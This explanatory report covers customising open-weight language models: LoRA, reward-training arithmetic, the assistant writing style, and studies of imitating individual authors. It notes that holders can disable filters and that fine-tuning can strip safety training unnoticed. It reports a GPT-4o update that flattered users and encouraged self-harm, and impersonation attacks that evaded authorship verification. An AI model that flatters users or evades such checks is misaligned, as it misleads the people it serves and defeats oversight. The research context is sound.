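# Open-weight language models and the difficulty of restricting how their style and behaviour are customised

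## What is an open-weight model, and what can its holder change?

An open-weight language model is a text-producing program whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. The makers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

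Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, and so change how the model writes and which requests it will carry out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that such models are difficult to manage because holders can modify them without limit, use them unobserved, and pass on copies that nobody can recall. Several common safeguards, including programs that detect machine-written text, rest on the assumption that a model still behaves as it did when its developer released it. How safe that assumption is depends on what a holder can change and how easily.

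### From weights to default behaviour

On disk, a model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with a short program that specifies how to combine them. Most of the weights are stored in matrices (rectangular grids). Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). None of the weights is a readable rule about tone or refusal, so an editor who dislikes a model's frequent semicolons cannot fix them by deleting a line from the file. The habit comes from many weights acting together, and removing it takes either further training or instructions that work around it.

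The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a one-page letter takes several hundred rounds.

In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model real text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The aim is to minimise the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. This value is almost 0 when p is close to 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The text contains trillions of tokens, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

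Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may produce "Paris" or four more quiz questions, since both kinds of continuation occur in the writing it learned from. It also has no fixed style and tends to match that of the preceding text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example conversations, then usually has people or other models score its answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model answers questions instead of continuing their text, declines certain requests, and has a recognisable tone. Its range of styles also narrows, because the scoring favours some kinds of answer. Default behaviour means how this released model writes and acts when nobody has changed its weights or instructions. Some developers also publish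 the base model, as DeepSeek did with V3, which lets a holder start from a version without the assistant's style.

### What a holder can change

The easiest thing to change is the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation that set the model's role and manner. In a chat product, the company writes a system prompt that customers normally cannot delete, and customers' own instructions are added to it. Someone running downloaded weights can write the entire system prompt or leave it out.

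Sampling settings govern how the program picks a token from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature, T. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the program converts scores into probabilities by

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their chances of being chosen are 73% and 27% at a temperature (T) of 1. The chances become 88% and 12% at T = 0.5, and 62% and 38% at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text more varied and less predictable, until it eventually stops making sense. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens before one is chosen. Chat products generally preset all of these for the user.

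External filters are programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Casper and colleagues think they are well worth releasing alongside open weights, but also trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Because a filter is separate from the model, the holder can run the model without it.

All of these leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few hundred letters in a firm's house style. The arithmetic is the same as in the original training, but the new examples replace the original corpus. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the computer has to hold the model plus several more numbers for each weight while training runs, which is expensive for a large model.

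LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, removes most of that expense. It leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. Choosing a small r, called the rank, reduces how many numbers must be trained. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

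BA cannot represent every possible correction, because each of its 4,096 rows is a combination of the same 16 patterns. LoRA therefore relies on the assumption that adapting a model takes a simple change relative to what the model already contains. This assumption tends to hold for style, because the model learned the vocabulary and grammar of many styles in pretraining and only has to be shifted towards one of them. It is less likely to hold when the model has to learn a large body of new facts.

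Training normally starts with B at zero, so W' equals W and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the holder can either add BA into W permanently, which leaves a model with the original size and speed, or keep the correction as a separate file. These files are small. In a model with 32 layers and four matrices of this size per layer, rank-16 corrections to all of them contain about 16.8 million numbers, which take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. The holder can therefore keep one copy of the weights and switch between many personas (characters or roles that a model takes on) by swapping files.

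Holders can also change a model in ways they didn't intend. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard evaluations often missed the damage.

Anyone can download Ergo, but at one byte per weight it would fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. LoRA does not reduce this much, because the original weights still have to be in memory while the small correction trains. Most people who customise a model of that size will rent the machines. Smaller models can run on consumer graphics cards, and the research institute Epoch AI reported in August 2025, in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, that such models match the best AI systems within a year or less.

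### Three kinds of access

Much of this is possible without holding the weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, which lets a customer's software call a model on the provider's servers. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer can then use the altered model without receiving a copy. The main difference from downloading the weights is that the provider keeps control of the model afterwards.

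| | Chat product | Provider's API with fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The provider | The provider, including the training examples | The holder, and any company whose machines the holder rents |
| Who can refuse a job? | The provider, through filters, the model's refusals and account bans | The provider, which can also turn down a fine-tuning job | No outsider, unless the holder relies on a rented service; the model's own refusals last until the holder changes them |
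| Who can update the model? | The provider, for everyone at once | The provider, which can also retire the version a customer has adapted | The holder; the developer can publish a new version but cannot replace old copies |
| Who can withdraw it? | The provider | The provider | Nobody, once copies exist |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say has over 3 million downloads a month. They note that removing a model from the big download sites makes it much harder to find, but that no reliable method exists to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.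 Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a user can keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it.

API access is less safe than the API column may suggest. Casper and colleagues observe that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning brings out harmful behaviour used providers' fine-tuning APIs, on models whose weights the researchers never held. A provider can inspect the training examples and still fail to foresee how they will change the model. Its advantage is that it may notice the harmful behaviour later and can then shut the altered model down.

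Customers can also use an open-weight model through a hosting service, which falls between holding the weights and using a closed model. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for example, offers open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Anews reports. The host runs the model on its own machines and sets the terms of use, so it has many of a closed provider's powers over the customer. But the customer can escape those powers by leaving, because the same weights are available elsewhere.

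### Open-weight and open-source

News reports often call these models "open-source", but the two terms have different meanings. Open-source software has public code that anyone may study, alter and redistribute. An open-source language model would similarly include the training code and a full account of the training data, but most developers who publish weights withhold at least some of this. Özcan and colleagues therefore reserve "open-weight" for models whose parameters people can download and freely modify, whatever else the developer withholds. Usage elsewhere is looser. For example, People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses "open source" throughout, while explaining that for AI models it mainly means open weights.

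The gap between open-weight and open-source models is wide in practice. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Fully open models do exist. Mozilla's chief technology officer mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released weights, data and training code together. Licences also differ. Open-source licences may not exclude any field of use, whereas Ergo's licence is free of charge but requires users to follow Amazon's acceptable use policy.

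The weights are enough for someone who only wants to change a model's habits. Without the training data, it is harder to understand where those habits come from, and nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without both the data and the code.

### The field in late 2026

Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. Anews lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai among them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in the autumn of 2026, is the largest open-weight model in the world according to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week. Ergo followed on 1 December. Amazon (2026) published a comparison with it, based largely on Amazon's own runs, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro has the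 best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo leads on the ninth and on Amazon's three internal tests. Not every strong Chinese model is open. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* notes that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, although its Qwen family is the most downloaded of all. Epoch AI's latest general estimate, which covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, is that open models lag closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). This counts an open model as level once the older closed one is no longer significantly better; if the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their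 best work. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind as the United States tightens access to chips and American laboratories make it harder to train on their models' outputs.

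## Why does a model have a recognisable style of its own?

A register is the variety of language that people use in a particular setting, such as a sermon, a lab report or a text message. A base model can write in many registers because pretraining penalises it for neglecting any of them. If 70% of the documents with a certain opening continue as news reports and 30% as blog posts, a model that gives those continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, measured as −log(p). A model that gives the news report 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever the document is a blog post. Matching the real proportions gives the lowest loss, so after pretraining the model's output is roughly as mixed as the text it learned from.

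Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example conversations, keeps the same loss, but its example answers are far more alike than web pages are. *LIMA* (2023), an early paper on how few examples this stage needs, used 1,000 varied prompts whose answers deliberately shared one style, that of a helpful AI assistant. A model that matches the proportions in such a set gives nearly all the probability to that one style. Reward training, the stage that favours high-scoring answers, often comes next, and a standard formula describes how it changes the probabilities.

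### The arithmetic of reward training

With nothing to hold it back, a model in reward training could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of a text y before reward training, and π(y) is its probability afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over texts generated by the trained model. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

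*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another cannot raise the total, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where R(y) is the reward, must have the same value for every text. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. New probability is proportional to old probability times exp(reward/β).

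The formula also works for a whole register if all its texts get the same reward. Suppose the polished tone of an assistant has 1% of the base model's probability, raters score it one point above everything else, and β is 0.1. The assistant register gets a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, and all the other registers together get 0.99. Its new share is 220 / (220 + 0.99), or about 99.6%. This share depends heavily on β. With the same one-point preference, it would be only 2.7% at β = 1, 6.9% at β = 0.5 and 60% at β = 0.2.

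GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With a weak KL penalty, such as β = 0.001, almost all the probability ends up on a single solution. They regard this loss of variety as the correct answer to the problem developers have set, so a better training algorithm would not fix it. They propose changing the rewards instead.

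The other registers become rare, but the formula never reduces their probability to zero. In the example, a register that had 20% of the base model's probability falls to about 0.09%, or one text in 1,100. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in general that if the starting model assigns some probability to every option, so does the optimum. Registers that earn equal rewards also keep their old proportions to one another. In theory, a second round of reward training at the same β, with a one-point preference the other way, would cancel the first exactly and restore the base model's mixture.

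Real models only approximate this ideal solution, because a network with a fixed design cannot represent every possible distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that under a weak penalty such a network tends towards a very small set of high-scoring outputs, losing more of the base model's variety than the ideal solution would. This prediction is qualitative, so how far any given model has gone in this direction has to be measured.

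### Which stage narrows the output?

Such a measurement is possible with Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published a copy after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these copies to generate 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives average changes as percentages of the base model's diversity. The preference stage trains the model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better.

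| Version | Supervised stage | Preference stage | Reward stage | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (learned from more varied sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

For Think, the supervised examples did nearly all the narrowing, and reward training on its own did very little. That small effect may still fit the formula, which leaves the balance between equally rewarded texts unchanged. Most of the RL-Zero models were rewarded for results such as correct maths, working code or following instructions, which don't obviously favour one register over another. The formula doesn't apply neatly to Think and Instruct, because their reward stage had no penalty for drift. The safest reading is that the formula explains how a modest preference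 can produce a dominant style, while the amount each stage contributes depends on the developer's data and rewards.

The supervised stage of Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the stage's wider range of sources. Further training on broader text can evidently undo some of the narrowing, which matters for anyone who wants to change a released model.

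Developers have a reason to accept the loss of variety. On a creative writing task, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and 16 from either post-trained version to about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The post-trained stories became more alike in content, though their wording was, if anything, more varied than the base model's.

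### The same openings, continued three ways

A model could lose variety without becoming recognisable. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested recognisability in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* by comparing the human author's continuation of an opening with one by a base model and one by the post-trained version of the same model. They used 500 openings of 75 to 100 tokens, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. Nearly all the source texts predate ChatGPT. The researchers kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one, and they filtered out degenerate base outputs.

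They then ran AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained outputs and 9.2% of the base outputs. GPTZero, the next most accurate, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. A machine wrote both sets, so these programs must be responding largely to something that post-training adds. Only Fast-DetectGPT did not follow this pattern, and it also wrongly flagged human text more often.

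For their second measure, which does not involve detectors, Anand and colleagues took each word in a continuation and found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs verbatim in a huge collection of text, almost all of it from before 2023. In all five genres, these runs averaged the most words in human text, fewer in base-model text and the fewest in post-trained text.

| Genre | Human | Base | Post-trained |
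|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The human column deserves little weight because the collection includes the sources of some test texts, so those texts overlap with themselves. The difference between the base and post-trained models is more informative, though a base model could also raise its score by reciting a memorised passage. That difference is small for opinion pieces, where the collection covers the source less directly.

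A more serious worry about the design is that some of the difference could come from the prompt. The base models received the raw opening to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat instruction to write, say, a news article beginning with the same words. To check, Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same raw opening. The post-trained version was still flagged more often, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. So the prompt format accounts for part of the headline gap, quite a large part for Qwen, and post-training accounts for much of the rest.

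They also located part of the signature inside most of the 11 post-trained models they examined by comparing the internal activity of base and post-trained versions, but this method largely failed for the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 families. They could not say which part of post-training produces the signature. The models in the detector comparison had between 3 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models of late 2026, and it is unknown whether the same percentages hold for those larger models.

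### Grammar, vocabulary and differences between models

The most detailed source describing the style, rather than just detecting it, is still a study of models from 2024. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. To compare the results with what the human authors wrote next, they counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features catalogued by the linguist Douglas Biber.

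GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as the human writers, and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. It used the passive without a named agent about half as often. The result was dense, noun-heavy prose, even in genres where people write very differently. GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of the texts it wrote for the study.

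Meta published both base and post-trained versions of Llama 3, which allowed a direct test of where these habits come from. The base versions used most of the features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions were further from those rates. The 70-billion-weight model had much the same habits as the 8-billion one. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the style. However, one of their simpler classifiers could still tell base output from human writing about 75% of the time. The base models also tended to repeat themselves, and the smaller one wrote the name Deborah 308 times in one document.

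Papers from 2026 report mostly similar results. Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, parsed English news text with a formal grammar and found that newer post-trained models vary their syntax, and especially their vocabulary, less than older models without that training. The two groups also differ in age, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training as the Llama pairs do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, as impersonal statements replaced first-person argument. Even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that machine-written text has a smaller vocabulary and more recycled phrases than human writing. One such phrase, "one of the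 most", occurs 2,787 times in its large machine-written corpus and 870 times in the human counterpart.

The finding of a smaller vocabulary seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 result, where post-training made wording more varied. The studies used different measures and different texts, and a base model that repeats itself would make its successor look varied by comparison, but nobody has established whether this explains the difference. The style is also much fainter in some kinds of writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tried to separate human from machine-influenced text by linguistic features and reached an AUC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Scientific prose may already be so impersonal and full of nouns that the default style changes it little.

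Each developer's models also have their own habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a given answer. It chose between the 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced the classifier's accuracy, so much of the difference between the models is in which words they use, regardless of order.

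Models remained easy to tell apart when prompts changed the format of their answers. In a similar test with four open-weight models, a classifier identified the model with 96.3% accuracy from ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt demanded one short paragraph, and 91.4% when it demanded plain text without lists or bold type. Changing the sampling settings barely changed a model's style, so a holder can't give it a different voice by adjusting the temperature. A classifier identified which of five temperatures had produced an answer 37.9% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

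Sun and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a model's style does not come entirely from post-training. Their classifier could tell the four base models apart with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Pretraining evidently gives models distinct styles too, perhaps because developers choose different text, and post-training makes those styles more distinct. The size of that increase is uncertain because the base models answered different prompts from the post-trained ones.

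*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a follow-up from November 2026, found that reviews by six newer models still fell into separate clusters, even though the reviews were meant to imitate particular human reviewers. Some models had a visibly wider range than others.

### Is post-training superficial?

If post-training gives a model little beyond a manner, then changing the manner should be cheap and should leave the model's abilities intact. *LIMA* put forward the strong version of this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. ("Alignment" here just means training a model to behave as an assistant.)

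Supporters point to how little it takes to turn a base model into a usable assistant. The 1,000 examples in LIMA were enough to produce a model that follows instructions well. LoRA makes only a small correction to the weights. A carefully written prompt can even get a base model to follow instructions without fine-tuning.

Critics reply that this holds for style but not for harder skills. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning kept improving as they added post-training examples, roughly following a power law. With suitable post-training, models also became much better at using facts absent from pretraining. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" and want researchers to test models on objective benchmarks as well as human preferences. *Extracting and Understanding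 the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial by adding only that part to a base model. This was enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but a gap remained in maths and truthfulness.

A higher score after post-training doesn't prove that the model has learned something new. On a set of school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model gave the right answer 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%. But when Karouzos and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each problem, every version, including the base model, got at least one right answer on 94% to 97% of them. On these problems, post-training mainly made the model more reliable at finding answers the base model could already reach.

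Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to replace them with a length. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

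The program may contain training examples, a LoRA file or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. A task is hard if, without a model, only a very long program can do it. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once the pretrained weights are available. No procedure can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

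In tests on maths problems, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion weights, programs of 151 kilobytes or less could produce strong performance on some tasks. A single photograph can be that large. Getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained took megabytes or even gigabytes, but after post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level.

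A small amount of information is enough to get useful work out of a base model, as the supporters hold, but the critics are right that post-training supplies much more than that, even if much of it only makes existing abilities easy to access. The supporters' point matters more for customisation, because someone who wants a model to write differently can start from the released version and keep its abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure style, so the number of kilobytes a new style would need is a guess, though the other evidence suggests that it is small. The released model can still produce the registers that post-training suppressed, with small probability, and raising the probability of something a model can already write takes much less training than teaching it from nothing.

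## How closely can a model be made to imitate a particular person?

Getting a model out of its default style is easier than getting it to write like one particular person. A register such as the business letter is very common in pretraining text, but an ordinary person's writing may hardly appear there, so the model has to learn that person's habits from samples. A user can put these in the prompt or use them for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has produced the closest imitations so far, but the results vary considerably with the person, the model and how researchers measure success.

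### Measuring resemblance

Several of these studies rely on a style embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's style. Two of the main studies use the same embedding model, LUAR-MUD, which turns any text into 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts to give similar lists to posts by the same user and dissimilar lists to posts by different users, without deciding in advance what each number should represent.

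To compare two texts with embeddings a and b, researchers compute the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Some papers instead report the cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance.

To interpret a distance such as 0.3, one needs to know how far apart real texts by the same person usually are. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Harshit Gupta and Shunichi Ishihara measured this using the Amazon reviews of 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two reviews by different people 0.371. A random same-author pair is closer together than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. The cut-off that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.265, and an imitation counts as successful if it lies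 within that distance of the target's real reviews.

Most impersonators don't need to pass a test this strict. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text that fails it could still deceive a recipient who isn't looking closely at the style.

### Imitation from a prompt

Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 people whose reviews were most alike in style. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person at a time, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of a product from a different category. In a simple prompt, they asked the model to learn the person's style. In a more complex one, they also mentioned rhythm, vocabulary and tone and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With two sets of sample reviews per person and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews, for a total of 2,400.

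| Model | Passed as the target author | Exact sentence matches, simple prompt | Exact sentence matches, complex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

DeepSeek 3.2 was the only open-weight model in the group. Its reviews were 0.48 away from the target's on average, which is further than one randomly chosen reviewer is from another. The model's own style evidently influenced the reviews more than the samples did.

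Gemini did much better, but largely by copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared two sets of reviews by the same people and found 58 sentences that matched exactly, so some repetition is normal. Gemini's reviews had around 700 exact matches with the samples, even when the prompt forbade copying. In other cases it changed only a word or two. One reviewer had complained that convincing Fitbit to implement something was the hard part, and Gemini repeated the complaint with "the developers" in place of "Fitbit". A style embedding can't distinguish copying from imitation, because a copied sentence is already in the author's style. The 32.5% therefore overstates how well Gemini had learned to imitate the reviewers.

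The study used only the most consistent reviewers, which probably helped the models too. People whose reviews varied more in style were harder to imitate, with a correlation between inconsistency and distance of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. A typical reviewer would therefore presumably be harder to imitate than those in the study. Having an unusual style did not reliably make a person harder to imitate.

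Earlier work on prompting reached similar conclusions. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few writing samples from everyday authors and scored the imitations on four datasets with several methods, including authorship verification and AI-text detection. Models struggled most with informal and varied writing. Matching the samples to the task in length and content helped somewhat, but the imitations still fell short. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested GPT-4o with prompts ranging from a plain request to a detailed role-playing instruction, and found that its imitations did not fool the verification methods.

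A determined attacker can do better than this. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks using open models got impersonations past verification systems up to 78% of the time. That figure is a maximum, but it suggests that the near-zero rates in the table apply more to casual users than to skilled ones.

### A more favourable result, on personal letters

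Another study that used LUAR-MUD found that prompted models were far more successful. Its material came from an experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, in which Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to produce short personal texts such as apologies, condolence letters and wedding vows. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four others, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves.

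Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, gave the same details to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with one of the texts the person had written alone. The models then wrote their own versions from scratch, and the person's other unaided text served as the standard of comparison. These are the average cosine similarities to that text:

| Text | Similarity to the person's own writing |
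|---|---|
| Unedited o4-mini draft | 0.498 |
| Draft edited by the person | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with one sample | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5, with one sample | 0.649 |
| Another unaided text by the same person | 0.701 |

The scores for the default draft and the person's own writing differ by 0.203 (0.701 − 0.498). Opus closed 0.145 of that gap, or 71%. Maier and colleagues report that the two models closed 71% to 75% of the gap and human editing closed 24%. The models' versions also scored higher than the human-edited ones on 77% and 79% of the individual tasks.

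In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues mistakenly showed the models both unaided texts, including the one used for scoring. Correcting this reduced the advantage over human editing from 1.18 standard deviations to 1.02.

Prompted models close nearly three quarters of the gap in one study but almost never pass as the author in the other, partly because closing most of a gap is easier than meeting a fixed threshold. GPT-5.5's similarity of 0.649 is a distance of 0.351, which would fail the review study's threshold of 0.265. The participants' own writing would fail too, since two unaided texts by the same person were 0.299 apart. A threshold set on the reviews, which ran to 700 words, therefore can't be applied to the letters, which ran to about 150. A shorter text presumably gives the embedding less information about the writer's style.

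The scoring is only part of the explanation. The review study also has a measurable gap, between the average distance for different people (0.371) and the average for the same person (0.197). Gemini closes about 41% of this gap, and the other five models close none of it.

The two gaps are measured from different starting points, however. Maier and colleagues start from a default machine draft. A model can close part of that gap just by sounding more like somebody writing a letter, without capturing anything specific to the person, and the 71% to 75% figure doesn't separate this from imitation of the person. The letters were also conventional in form and came with details in the person's own words, whereas the reviewers' imitators had to invent their content. The models in the letter study were slightly newer too. Any of these differences could matter, and finding out how much would require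 testing the same models on both tasks. Until then, it seems safest to conclude that prompted models can move a long way from their default style towards a person's, but usually not far enough to pass as that person under close analysis.

The 24% for human editing also doesn't show that models imitate people's styles better than people do, because the editors revised a draft in the default style, while the models wrote from scratch using a sample. Maier and colleagues describe this as a comparison of two workflows.

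The editing experiment does show how persistent the default style is. Editing moved drafts towards the person's own writing by 0.55 standard deviations, and towards that person more than towards other participants, so people were adding something individual. Some of the successful changes were tiny, such as replacing "assistance" with "help", or were probably typing errors. Still, the edited drafts remained closer to machine text than to the editor's unaided writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the editor's unaided writing, because everyone had left much of the same default style unchanged.

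The participants didn't seem to notice this. They rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overlook traces of the model's style, or the embedding may count features that people don't regard as part of their style. Participants' ratings correlated only weakly with the embedding's scores (0.24), so the second explanation is hard to dismiss. The weak correlation is also a reason not to treat the embedding results as a direct measure of whether a text "sounds like" someone.

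### Fine-tuning on an author's books

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from human readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

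In the first part, the MFA writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a description of what the new passage should contain. In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They bought the books, divided them into short excerpts, and trained the model to produce each excerpt from a summary of its content. They left out the passage the test was based on.

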